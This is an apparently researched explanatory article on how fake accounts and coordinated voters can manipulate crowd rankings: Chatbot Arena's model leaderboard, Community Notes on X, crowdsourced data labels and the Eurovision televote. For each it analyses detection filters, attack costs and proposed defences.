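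The second defence, the likelihood test, detected random voters and one of the two attack methods that manipulate every comparison. When an attacker using that method mixed in some normal votes, detection fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The other method, which needs only the public scores, was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

The third defence filters individual votes rather than accounts, so it does not matter how many accounts the attacker has. The site uses past scores to calculate each model's chance of winning, and discards a vote if the losing model's chance was above a set threshold, such as 90%. Lowering the threshold to 70% discards many more votes.

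| Attacker's method | Places gained, 90% threshold | Places gained, 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only on the target, otherwise abstains | 5 | 3 |
| Votes on everything, using past votes | 10 | 6 |
| Votes on everything, using public scores | 9 | 7 |

So even the strict filter left the stronger attacks with most of their effect. It would also distort honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the 70% threshold discards every new vote for the weaker one, and the stronger model appears to win all of the new comparisons. A model that past users underrated would have trouble climbing, because the filter would throw out many of its wins. (Filters that reward agreement with other users run into related problems on Community Notes.)

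Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. An honest person's votes should help any given model about half the time and hurt it the other half. But the operator does not know which model to suspect, and with 339 models, an honest voter who casts three votes will have helped about 42 of them every time by chance. The chance of even one such coincidence falls below 1% only after about 16 votes. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who manipulates only some of their votes, or divides them among a group, would still be difficult to find.

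They also recommend verified logins and a limit on how many comparisons people can view without voting. The limit would make attackers vote on pairs that do not include the target, which weakens the attack if they can't work out how those votes affect the target. It would have made little difference to Huang, Nasr and colleagues' attacker, because voting at random in the other comparisons was about as effective as skipping them.

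Two other proposals deal with manipulation that needs no fake voters. One groups similar prompts and gives each group equal weight, so that asking many Hungarian questions cannot raise the rank of a model that is good at Hungarian. The other gives more weight to wins by strong models. In tests where copies of a model were added, it cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Fleisig and colleagues have not tested it against fake votes.

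None of these methods combines evidence across all the accounts, though the combined evidence can be much stronger. Suppose Claude normally gets 10,000 honest votes a month and wins 60% of them. If an attacker adds 3,127 wins in one month, Claude's win rate rises to 69.5%. That is about 1,250 more wins than expected, or 22 standard deviations, even if every account behind them looks ordinary. As with an excess of new accounts, the operator could not tell from this which votes to remove, and the cause could be innocent, such as an update to the model. Spread over a year, the same votes would raise the win rate by only one percentage point, which a change in who visits the site could easily do. The slower attack would also have less effect, because 120,000 honest votes would arrive during that year.

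### What has happened on the live site

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the operator about the weakness in August 2024 and then worked with its team. According to their article, the site already had Cloudflare bot protection, detection of malicious users and rate limits, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. LMArena's older policy named Sybil attacks as a particular concern and announced plans for statistical methods and optional logins. Optional logins force an attacker to buy accounts only if the site gives less weight to votes from people who are not logged in.

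Arena's policy of April 2026 explains how the site chooses and scores models but has no section on fake accounts. It does not state a limit on votes per person, a threshold for suspicious behaviour or how many votes were rejected. Keeping such details secret makes the defences harder to get around, but outsiders then cannot put real values into the cost formula or tell how many fakes the defences would miss.

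As of late 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a successful fake-vote attack on the live leaderboard. The operator said in a note in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' January 2025 article that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because the operator would also be unaware of an attack its tests could not detect.

In at least one public post, an anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged votes on the site and won at least $10,000 by betting on the ranking. The operator replied that attackers may not notice when the site filters out their votes, and promised a test showing that this kind of attack fails. The forum then removed the post at the operator's request. Some readers fairly objected that the operator had not said whether it caught these particular votes, but the user's claim also remains unconfirmed.

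In the best-documented case of gaming the leaderboard, which involved no fake voters, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in 2025. It took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to human voters, and that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model.

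No test of accounts could have caught this, because real people were voting for the answers they preferred. The operator responded by changing the rules for models. Under the current policy, a company that wants a model's score published before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

Paid voters would be as hard to detect as Meta's admirers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough money could hire many people to cast legitimate-looking votes and avoid any detection. They therefore aim to make the attack expensive, and judge a defence by how many malicious votes an account can cast before the test flags it.

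## Community Notes and crowdsourced labels: filters that trust agreement

The test proposed for Chatbot Arena compares an account's votes with a record of how honest users voted in the past. An operator without a trusted record can instead compare participants with one another and give less weight to those who often disagree with the majority. This works well against a few fakes, but the fakes' votes also help determine the majority. Once there are enough fakes, the method gives less weight to honest participants because they are the ones who disagree with the majority.

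Suppose ten honest raters answer 100 yes-or-no questions. All ten get the 50 easy questions right. On each of the 50 hard ones, six are right and four are wrong, with the errors spread evenly so that every rater gets 60% of the hard questions right. An attacker adds fake raters that answer every question wrongly. The operator takes the majority answer to each question, removes everyone who agreed with the majority on fewer than two thirds of the questions, and counts again.

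| Fakes | Correct majority answers | Honest raters' agreement with the majority | Fakes' agreement with the majority | Correct answers after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 0% | 100 |
| 3 to 9 | 50 | 70% | 50% | 100 |
| 11 or more | 0 | 20% | 100% | 0 |

Three fakes added to ten honest raters win every hard question by seven votes to six, but their answers to the easy questions expose them, and the filter reverses their effect. The filter raises the number of fakes needed to change the result from three to eleven. Eleven fakes outvote even a unanimous honest crowd, and the filter then removes all ten honest raters. With two or ten fakes, some of the votes are tied.

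Three fakes are again enough if they answer the easy questions correctly and lie only on the hard ones. They agree with the majority on all 100 questions and each honest rater agrees on 70, so everyone passes the filter and the 50 hard answers stay wrong. If the operator weights votes by agreement instead of removing raters, the wrong answer's lead on each hard question grows from 7–6 to 5.8–4.2. If the operator raises the pass mark to 75%, only the fakes pass the filter.

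### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows the note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that the software expects from a particular rater:

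expected rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant).

Here μ is a constant for the whole site. The position and the slant are numbers on a hidden scale of opinion, which in practice mostly runs from the political left to the right. The software works from the ratings alone and picks the numbers that best reproduce all of them at once, so people who rate the same notes in the same way end up close together.

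The software also penalises large values for helpfulness and slant. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on slant. A note therefore gets little credit for being helpful if slant can explain its popularity. A note needs a helpfulness score above 0.4 to be published.

The effect is easiest to see with raters at only two positions, +0.5 and −0.5. The scores below come from the formula for notes with an average number of ratings (about 69). μ and every rater's leniency are set to 0.17, the value Selvam and colleagues used.

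| Who rates the note | Their ratings | Helpfulness score | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally | All helpful | 0.57 | Yes |
| Only one side | All helpful | 0.28 | No |
| Both sides equally | One side helpful, the other not helpful | 0.14 | No |

A thousand fake raters with the same opinions would therefore have trouble getting a note published, which is an advantage over a plain vote. But a note can also fail despite a large majority behind it. If both sides like it equally, its score passes 0.4 only when about 80% of the ratings are "helpful". Raters who want to block it need to supply only about a fifth of the ratings, or less if some honest raters also dislike it.

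### How X removes inaccurate raters

X also filters raters by agreement. An older version of the rules, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, describes two rounds of scoring. After the first round, X checks how often each rater's verdict matched the note's final status, and the second round leaves out anyone who scores below 0.66. A rater also needs at least ten ratings before any of them can count in the second round.

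The score is (s − 10h)/t, where t is the number of ratings that X checks, s is how many of them matched the outcome, and h is the number of notes the rater called helpful that other raters had clearly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone who matched the outcome seven times out of ten scores 0.7 and stays in. Approving one abusive note cancels ten matches, so a rater with an otherwise perfect record needs 30 checked ratings to stay in after doing so.

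X checks only ratings made before the rater could have known the outcome, so an attacker can't build up a good record by copying the published verdicts on old notes. But it also checks only ratings of notes that end up as "helpful" or "not helpful", and 88% of notes in the data that Selvam and colleagues used had neither status. If people who want to block a note succeed in keeping it undecided, their ratings of it never count against them.

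### How many bad raters it takes to block good notes

Nobody knows which raters on X are honest, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on invented ratings. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread across notes and raters in the same uneven way as on X. Every note had a true helpfulness and a true slant, so the researchers could check which notes the algorithm should have published. (In their account, a note's slant must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.)

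They then made some of the raters malicious. One kind works alone and marks down any note that deserves to be published. The other kind coordinates and marks down only those deserving notes that slant a certain way, as partisans might do to protect their own side from correction. Both kinds rate all other notes honestly.

| | Independent bad raters | Coordinated bad raters |
|---|---|---|
| Which good notes they mark down | All | Only those with one slant |
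| Share at which none of those notes gets published | About 12% | About 20% |
| Effect on other good notes | None are left | Almost none |

When independent bad raters make up 12% of all raters, the system fails completely, and every note it still publishes is one it should have rejected. If they misbehave only about 70% of the time, they must make up more than 20% of raters to cause the same failure. Coordinated bad raters start to affect the results at about 5%. As their share grows to 20%, the proportion of targeted notes that get published falls from about 20% to about 1%, while the system still publishes notes with the opposite slant as before.

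Those percentages assume that honest raters are not polarised and choose what to rate regardless of its slant. When Truong and colleagues varied both assumptions, the share of coordinated bad raters needed to block 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%.

The algorithm also makes many mistakes without any bad raters. In the baseline simulation, it failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of the notes that deserved publication. In a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. Many of the baseline misses probably come from having too few ratings per note, which no filter for bad raters can fix.

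Truong and colleagues blame the collapse on X's filter, which removes almost all the bad raters while they are rare but stops detecting them once there are enough of them to shift the consensus. Their supplement suggests that this is not the main reason, because the error rates were largely the same with the filter switched off. The 80% requirement seems a better explanation. If nine out of ten honest raters like a note, bad raters can bring it below 80% when they make up about 11% of all raters. If every honest rater likes it, they need to make up about 20%. Both figures are close to the simulated ones.

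The filter also removed more honest raters than bad ones when the bad raters coordinated, even when it caught a good portion of them. The small example suggests this would happen, since raters who lie about only a few notes agree with the consensus on nearly all the others. With 10% bad raters, the simulation would have 1,075 of them. If the filter caught 1,000, it would also have removed more than 1,000 honest people.

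In these simulations, bad raters replace honest ones. An attacker who adds accounts instead needs slightly more of them to reach the same share. Making up 12% of all raters takes about 14 new accounts for every 100 honest raters, and making up 20% takes 25. X's data from June 2025 contains about 1.15 million raters, so an attacker would need about 157,000 new accounts for 12% or 288,000 for 20%. Both numbers are probably too high, because many of the 1.15 million hardly rate anything and an attacker's accounts can be more active than average.

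Blocking a single note takes far fewer fake raters. If 69 honest raters all call it helpful, roughly 20 fakes are enough to keep its score below 0.4.

An operator could notice a campaign against one side's notes because so few of them would get published. It would need to know which way each note slants, but the algorithm's own estimates of slant become unreliable under attack. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend judging slant by a method outside the algorithm. Independent bad raters would be harder to detect because they don't favour a side, so the operator would have to check the quality of the published notes separately.

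### Getting a bad note published

An attacker may also want X to publish a note that should not be published, which takes fake accounts on both sides of the opinion scale. In the two-position example, a note with 69 helpful ratings from one side scores 0.28, and three helpful ratings from the other side raise its score to about 0.41. These few ratings have such a large effect because the software treats support from the other side as evidence that slant does not explain the note's popularity.

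A rater's position depends only on past ratings, so one person can control accounts that appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts, each with 100 past ratings, and the algorithm spread them across positions from −0.4 to 0.4. They then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each note would need for its helpfulness score to pass 0.4.

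| Score before the attack | Notes that fewer than ten ratings could push above 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| Below 0.4 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The lower figures assume that the fakes reach only the positions achieved in the simulation, and the higher ones allow more extreme positions. So the scoring method gives good protection to notes that raters clearly dislike, and little to those that are already near the threshold. (The formula has odder properties too. In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score.)

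Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers a month's phone service for ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at five cents each. This leaves out the ratings that gave the accounts their positions, which add $50 at 100 ratings per account. But the attacker can reuse the accounts on other notes, so the cost per note falls with each one.

### What X has changed

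*Gaming Consensus* has seven authors, four of whom work on Community Notes at X. It is the closest thing to a reply from the company, though it mentions the simulations by Truong and colleagues without testing or disputing them. It also points out that X does not rely on the scoring formula alone.

One safeguard requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the opinion scale, which would raise the number of fakes needed in the example above from three to four. Another recalculates a note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a third searches for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes. The last two affect attackers more if they reuse accounts. Ten accounts that rate one note together show little sign of coordination, but the same ten rating 50 notes form an obvious group, so attackers who want to stay hidden have to keep buying new accounts.

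X has also added a check because of this research. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need ratings, and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X does not publish the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker who needed ten of the solicited ratings would have to control about 1,000 accounts, at a total of $3,000 a month. The number of fakes needed would depend on the size of the whole membership, as it did for poll panels, rather than on the few dozen people who rate one note.

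This check and the four-ratings rule can only stop a note from appearing, while the check on very active raters makes a note wait for more ratings. None of the three helps when bad raters suppress a good note, which is the attack Truong and colleagues simulated. The search for groups of accounts may help, since X can discard the ratings of a group it finds.

Later ratings also correct attacks that promote a bad note better than attacks that block a good one. Once a note appears under a post, many more people rate it, and a bad note may soon lose its status. A blocked note never gets those extra ratings because it isn't shown under the post.

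### Attacks that look like ordinary disagreement

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the system. During the 2024 British election campaign, five accounts targeted corrective notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservatives. They rated 97% of those notes unhelpful and posted their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the corrective notes disappeared. It is not known who ran the accounts, so there could have been five activists or one person with five identities.

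It is hard to judge how much the five achieved, because notes often disappear without any attack. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X had published up to mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their published status. Notes about politics and notes on posts by influential users were especially likely to lose it, and Sunak's tweets were both political and influential. The published notes had an average of 183 ratings, so five ratings would be less than 3% of the total. They could make a difference while a note was new and had only 25 ratings, or if its score was barely above 0.4.

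Chuai and colleagues also found that once a note appears, the number of ratings usually jumps, with people who tend to agree with the note's author becoming more supportive and people who tend to disagree becoming more hostile. Their calculations suggest that the hostile ratings contribute substantially to notes disappearing. Ordinary partisans, each acting alone, can therefore have the same effect as a small group of fake accounts, and an operator could not tell the two apart just by looking at which notes had lost their status.

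Partisans can also organise in the open. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors*, an account called Shadow of Ezra received a note on one of its posts and asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to vote it down. The note lost its status after about 24 hours. The journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel. One lost note does not prove that the appeal worked, because many notes disappear anyway. But if one subscriber in a thousand had responded, 160 real people would have voted against the note, far more than it takes to make most notes fail.

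### Crowdsourced labels

Companies and researchers also pay crowds to label data, such as whether a sentence sounds positive or negative. Since workers make mistakes, several label each item, and software combines their answers. The software could take a majority vote, but many methods also estimate how reliable each worker is. They start with a rough guess at the correct labels, score workers by how well they match it, give higher-scoring workers more weight, and repeat until the answers stop changing. This is the filter from the small example with gradual weights.

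*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods on a well-known set of sentiment labels. It has 1,000 items, each with about 20 labels from a pool of 85 workers. The researchers added fake workers who all gave the wrong label. The table shows the share of items that each method still got right.

| Fakes per item | Injected share | CRH | CATD | ACCU | TruthFinder |
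|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 95.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 55.7% |
| 10 | 33% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 49.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.2% |

With one to five fakes per item, CRH, CATD and ACCU were 4 to 26 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. With ten, CATD and ACCU were 29 points less accurate than majority voting. With twenty, as many fakes as honest labels, CRH, CATD and ACCU got every item wrong, and majority voting did no better. TruthFinder lost accuracy from the start and ended up about as accurate as a coin toss.

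With ten fakes, majority voting got only about 29% of items right. Ten fakes win any item on which fewer than 15 of the 20 honest workers are right, and on a typical item only 14 were. CATD and ACCU did even worse because the fakes were on the majority side for most items, so both methods treated them as the best workers and followed them on the remaining items too. CRH still worked with ten fakes, so the details of the weighting matter. But no method was tested with between ten and twenty fakes, so CRH could start to fail anywhere in that range.

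Surprisingly, ACCU did better with five fakes than with one, reaching a perfect score. This is probably because a worker who is always wrong about a two-way choice is as informative as one who is always right. Once the method has recognised such a worker, it can count every answer as a vote for the opposite. Real attackers would rarely be wrong every time. They would have to know the correct label of every item, and could avoid revealing it by answering some items honestly, as the cleverer fakes did in the small example. The good results with one to five fakes may therefore be too optimistic.

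Maguluri and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that these methods fail when the number of fakes is about equal to the number of honest workers who give the right answer. For the sentiment data, they predict a collapse between 14 and 20 fakes and say that the results agree. The CRH results do, but CATD and ACCU had already collapsed at ten. The rule leaves out honest mistakes, which help the attacker when there are only two possible answers. If 14 workers are right and six are wrong, nine fake votes are enough to win by 15 to 14.

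Honest mistakes matter less when there are many possible wrong answers, because the mistakes are scattered among them. In a second test, the researchers used author lists collected from 895 online bookshops and checked the results for 100 books. For a typical book, four shops gave the most common correct version of the authors' names.

| Fakes per book, all giving the same wrong answer | CRH | CATD | ACCU | TruthFinder |
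|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 59% | 42% | 29% | 12% |
| 10 | 23% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

When each fake gave a different wrong answer instead, all four methods stayed between 53% and 58%, the same level as with one fake, even with ten fakes per book. Fakes that contradict each other don't make each other look reliable, so they get their power from agreeing. That agreement could also expose them, because honest shops seldom make exactly the same mistake. None of the four methods, in the versions tested, looks for such copying.

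### Judging workers by something other than agreement

Fakes can't vote themselves a good reputation if the operator judges workers on evidence from outside the vote. Maguluri and colleagues built a database system that, for the sentiment data, ranks workers by their results on a separate 20-question qualification test. A label from the top group overrides any number of labels from the others. The system got 92.7% of the items right whether there was one fake per item or twenty.

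The result stays constant because the fakes in the experiment had not taken the qualification test, so they could never enter the top group, no matter how many were added. With ten or fewer fakes, the system did slightly worse than CRH because it ignores most of what the lower-ranked workers know.

An attacker can get around the test by taking it first and answering honestly. Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that once fakes are in the top group, their system gives no protection. The test still makes an attack more work, because each fake has to pass before it can do any harm, but answering 20 questions takes little effort. Operators can ask for evidence that is harder to produce in bulk, such as links to already trusted users.

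## The Eurovision televote: coordinated voters who are real people

An operator can also make fakes more expensive by charging for each vote. The Eurovision Song Contest, in which national broadcasters each enter a song, charges for votes in its *televote*, the public vote by phone, text message and internet. In 2025, Israel's entry came first in the televote after the Israeli government urged people across Europe to vote 20 times each, the most the rules allowed. Nobody has found fake votes. The dispute is about coordinated participants, real people who vote to a shared plan, and how few of them it takes to change the result.

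Each country awards two sets of points, one from its public and one from a jury of music professionals. In each set the favourite song gets 12 points, the next gets 10, and the eight after that get 8 down to 1. Viewers in countries that do not take part vote together as the "Rest of the World", which awards one more set of public points.

### What happened in 2025

Israel's government had promoted its entries for years. It spent more than $800,000 on advertising around the 2024 contest, according to Ynet's *How Israel ‘co-opted’ Eurovision*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The foreign ministry confirmed that it had "acted among friendly audiences to increase voting" that year, as quoted by Wiwibloggs (2025).

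The 2025 campaign is well documented, partly by the organiser's fact-checkers. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Israeli government agency paid for adverts targeting Eurovision Song Contest public vote* (2025) traced the advertisements to the agency's verified Google account. The agency's videos reminded viewers in 35 countries, in their own languages, that they could vote up to 20 times. Artists and broadcasters from several other countries also advertised, though some of their ads did not ask for votes.

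In the final on 17 May, the public gave Israel 297 points, more than any other entry. The juries gave it only 60, and it finished second to Austria. Spain's broadcaster called for an audit of the televote. Slovenia's broadcaster had already asked for more data after the 2024 contest and said it never got a reply.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which runs the contest, replied that its voting partner, Once, had recorded a valid vote in every country and that an independent monitor had reviewed the data. Contest director Martin Green later called Israel's campaign "excessive" but the result "true and fair". However, Ynet reports that the contest's governing body saw only "top-line" figures and that the organisers did not commission a full outside investigation.

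In December 2025, the EBU's members approved new voting rules instead of voting directly on whether Israel could stay. Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain then withdrew, partly because of the televote but also to protest against the war in Gaza.

The allegation is that coordinated repeat voting explains Israel's wins. ESCToday's *NYT exposes Israel's Eurovision vote campaign* reports that the New York Times found the pattern hard to explain otherwise, because Israel came first in countries where polls showed strong opposition to its government. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because viewers can vote for a song but not against one. If a minority all vote for Israel and everyone else divides their votes among 25 other songs, Israel can win in a country where most people dislike its government, with or without a campaign. In the Times of Israel, Alkobi Fishman also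 objects that the investigation treats Israel's advertising as an influence on voters but treats the campaigns to exclude Israel only as background.

The New York Times found no evidence of bots or covert manipulation. No one has shown how many of the votes came from people who used their full allowance, because the EBU has not released those figures.

### What 20 votes each can do

If one song leads another by D votes, and each committed supporter of the trailing song can cast c votes, D/c supporters can close the gap. The best-documented example is Spain. ESCXTRA (2025) gives the Spanish total as 142,688 votes, of which 111,565 were cast online. Israel received 33.34%, or about 47,570 votes, and Ukraine came second with about 9,620.

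The New York Times calculated that 482 people casting 20 votes each would have been enough to beat Ukraine. This is correct, but it applies to a song that starts with no votes, and the same 482 people could have put almost any other song ahead of Ukraine. It doesn't show whether organised voters decided the result in Spain, where Israel won by 37,950 votes. To have done that, they must have cast at least 37,950 votes, which takes 1,898 people at 20 votes each.

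It is also possible to work out when repeat voting would have changed the Spanish winner. Israel had 4.9 times as many votes as Ukraine, so it also had more voters unless its supporters cast, on average, at least 4.9 times as many votes each. If Ukraine's supporters averaged two votes, Israel's would have had to average almost ten. If Ukraine's averaged more than about four, Israel's could not have made up the difference even by all casting 20. (This assumes one payment method per person.)

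Buying the votes would not be expensive either. *How Many Votes Did Each Song Receive In The Televote?* (Robertson, 2025) gives prices per vote from one Danish krone (about 13 cents) to €1.50 in Finland. At those prices, 9,620 votes would cost between about €1,300 and €14,400, far less than the advertising did.

### Why halving the cap may change little

For 2026, the EBU cut the limit from 20 votes to ten. The New York Times calculated that beating Ukraine in Spain would then take 963 people instead of 482. That calculation leaves Ukraine's total at 9,620 votes, but the new limit would reduce that total too if some of Ukraine's supporters had also been casting 20 votes.

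Suppose an organised group wants to help a song that has 1,000 fewer ordinary supporters than a rival. The table shows how many people the group needs for the song to draw level if each of them casts all the votes allowed.

| How the 1,000 extra supporters vote | Cap of 20 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 800 cast one vote, 200 cast the maximum | 240 | 280 | 1,000 |
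| All cast the maximum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a share q of ordinary supporters cast the maximum of c votes and the rest vote once, the group needs q + (1 − q)/c people for each extra supporter the rival has. Halving the maximum doubles the required group size only if q is zero. If one in five ordinary supporters casts the maximum, lowering it from 20 to 10 increases the required size by a sixth.

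Nobody outside the EBU and its partners knows q, and it can't be calculated from the published totals, which are numbers of votes, not voters. Belgium's 220,554 votes in the 2025 final, reported by Wiwibloggs, could have come from as few as about 11,000 payment methods or as many as 220,554.

The cap also applies to each phone line or bank card, not each person. According to Eurovision Stars (2025), the EBU's media director, Jean Philip De Tender, defended the old limit by saying that families watch together and each child may want to vote for a different song. Several people can therefore share the votes on one card, and someone with several cards can vote up to the cap on each.

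Wright (2026), in *How Effective Is The Televote’s Move To A Ten-Vote Maximum At Eurovision?*, describes a test of the new limit during the second semi-final. One person with one device, nine bank cards and nine email addresses cast 90 votes for the same two countries in under 16 minutes. The system accepted every card, although it may have discarded the votes later. This is a small Sybil attack, since the system treated one voter as nine. If each person had cast 90 votes for the same song, 107 people could have beaten the total Ukraine received from Spain.

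In *Eurovision’s Voting Reform Overhaul*, Robertson (2025) suggested keeping ten votes per payment method but allowing no more than five for any one song. That would halve an organised group's power again while letting a family back several favourites, but it would not stop people from using more cards.

### Small countries, equal points

A song that wins a country's televote gets 12 points whether the country casts 5,000 votes or a million. Italy's broadcaster has to publish exact percentages, and Robertson found that over five years the winner of the Italian televote averaged 24.53% of the vote and the song in tenth place 2.82%. The next table applies these shares to countries with different vote totals and shows how many people, casting ten votes each, could lift a song with no other support to first or tenth place. Only the middle total is real, and it comes from Spain.

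| Votes cast in the country | People needed for tenth place (1 point) | People needed for first place (12 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 123 |
| 142,688 | 403 | 3,501 |
| 1,500,000 | about 4,230 | about 36,800 |

The number of coordinated voters needed depends on how many people vote, not on the country's population. Belgium, with about a quarter of Spain's population, cast more votes than Spain in 2025. The percentages are only a rough guide because countries differ. Robertson warns strongly about the assumption that they all vote like Italy, and in Spain the second-placed song got less than half the Italian average for that position.

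Splitting the vote by country reduces the number of votes an attacker needs to change the overall result, even if all the countries are the same size. Suppose a million people choose between two songs by coin toss. If all the votes go into one count, the typical margin is 800 votes. If the voters are split into 25 countries of 40,000, the typical margin in each country is 160. When one song wins by 13 countries to 12, an attacker has to reverse only one country, which typically takes about 160 votes, or about 20 if the attacker knows which country is closest. If one song leads by 2% in every country, reversing 13 countries takes about 10,000 votes, compared with 20,000 in a single count.

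But the split limits what a huge campaign in one place can achieve. Israel's lead of 37,950 votes in Spain earned it just two more points than second place would have. Across all countries, Robertson estimates that Israel received about three million votes, more than twice as many as any other entry. Most of that lead earned no extra points, and Estonia came second in public points although he estimates it was sixth in votes. So an attacker does best with small groups in many countries, especially countries where few people vote.

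### The 2026 contest

For 2026, the EBU also brought juries back to the semi-finals, after three years in which the public alone had chosen the finalists. It increased national juries from five members to seven. It discouraged "disproportionate" promotion, particularly by governments, and barred broadcasters and artists from helping with outside campaigns that could influence the vote. It also announced better detection of coordinated and fraudulent voting. Robertson asked what "disproportionate" meant and what the penalties would be, since the announcement explained neither.

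The promotion rule had an early test when the team behind Israel's 2026 singer, Noam Bettan, circulated posts asking people to vote for him ten times. The EBU formally warned Israel's broadcaster and asked for the posts to be removed. Ynet reported that other countries were meanwhile organising their own emigrant communities.

The juries' return changed who reached the final. ESCToday's *Eurovision 2026 semi final 1 split results revealed* (2026) reports that Belgium and Sweden qualified from the first semi-final almost entirely on jury points, while Estonia narrowly missed out despite doing better with the public than some of the qualifiers. Juries dilute ordinary public votes as much as organised ones.

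Bulgaria won the final with 516 points, and Israel came second again with 343. *Eurovision 2026* (Carniel, 2026) describes this as the largest gap between first and second in the contest's history. Bulgaria also won the televote, with 312 points. Israel's televote score fell from 297 to 220, while its jury score rose from 60 to 123, according to ESCBeat's *Eurovision 2026 results statistical analysis* (2026).

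Israel's public score fell by 77 points after the cap was lowered, but the voting countries and the competing songs had changed too. Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland, which had together given Israel 34 public points in 2025, did not take part in 2026. Three other countries had returned, and Bulgaria's song was popular nearly everywhere. Norway voted in both years, and its public gave Israel 10 points in 2025 and 5 in 2026, although the head of a Norwegian pro-Israel group with 15,000 members told the New York Times that he had urged them to vote. A weaker bloc, a less popular song or stronger competition would each produce that result. The EBU would have to publish how many votes were cast for each song with each payment method before anyone could tell these explanations apart.

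### Ranking three songs instead

The EBU is now considering a much larger change. Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026) describes a proposal under which each person would vote once, ranking three songs to receive 12, 10 and 8 points. Voting would move entirely online by 2028 and cost at most €1.99 in participating countries. Broadcasters have until 8 January 2027 to respond.

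According to ESCplus España's *Eurovisión plantea eliminar definitivamente las llamadas y los SMS del televoto* (2026), one aim of the new system is to reduce strategic bloc voting. Making people choose three songs would not do this by itself, because members of a bloc can give their 10 and 8 points to songs that have no chance. Most of the protection would come from limiting each person to one ballot. If Ukraine's 9,620 votes in Spain came from 4,810 people voting twice, 482 people could outvote them under the 2025 rules. Under the new system, those 4,810 people would each give Ukraine 12 points, and it would take 4,811 organised voters to outvote them.

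The second and third choices would also help songs with broad support. A song that a third of voters put first and nobody else ranks would average 4 points per ballot. A rival that more than 40% of voters put second would beat it, even with no first places. But none of this stops an attacker if the system only checks that each card votes once.

### What a detector could look for

The EBU caught a group of coordinated voters in 2022, but they were jurors, not televoters. ESCXTRA's *EBU updates voting rules ahead of Eurovision 2026* reports that six national juries in one semi-final ranked each other's songs very high, much higher on average than the other juries did. Each jury then had only five members but awarded as many points as a whole country's public, so very few people had to cooperate.

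Those rankings were unusually good evidence. If juries ranked 17 songs at random, the chance that one jury would put five particular songs in its top five is 1 in 6,188, and the chance that two juries would each do so for their own five is 1 in 38 million. Real juries don't rank at random and may all admire the same good songs, but the remaining juries had heard the same performances, so they served as a comparison group. The favours were also mutual, which similar taste does not easily explain.

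A televote bloc usually backs one song and gets nothing in return from other voters. Its members pay with their own cards and may like the song. If 500 of them each vote 20 times, their records look the same as those of 500 devoted fans. Voting many times is not suspicious in itself, because the contest encouraged it. The head of the Norwegian group said when his members voted, Eurovision's automated system invited them to do so up to 20 times.

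The operator could still compare the share of payment methods that reached the limit for each song. If that share was a fifth for most songs but three fifths for one, that song's total would depend unusually heavily on repeat voters. The operator could then recount the country's votes, counting each payment method only once per song. If the order of the songs changed, the published ranking would reflect how often people voted more than how many people voted for each song. The recount doesn't require anyone to decide which voters were coordinated, but it would penalise a song with a small, enthusiastic following.

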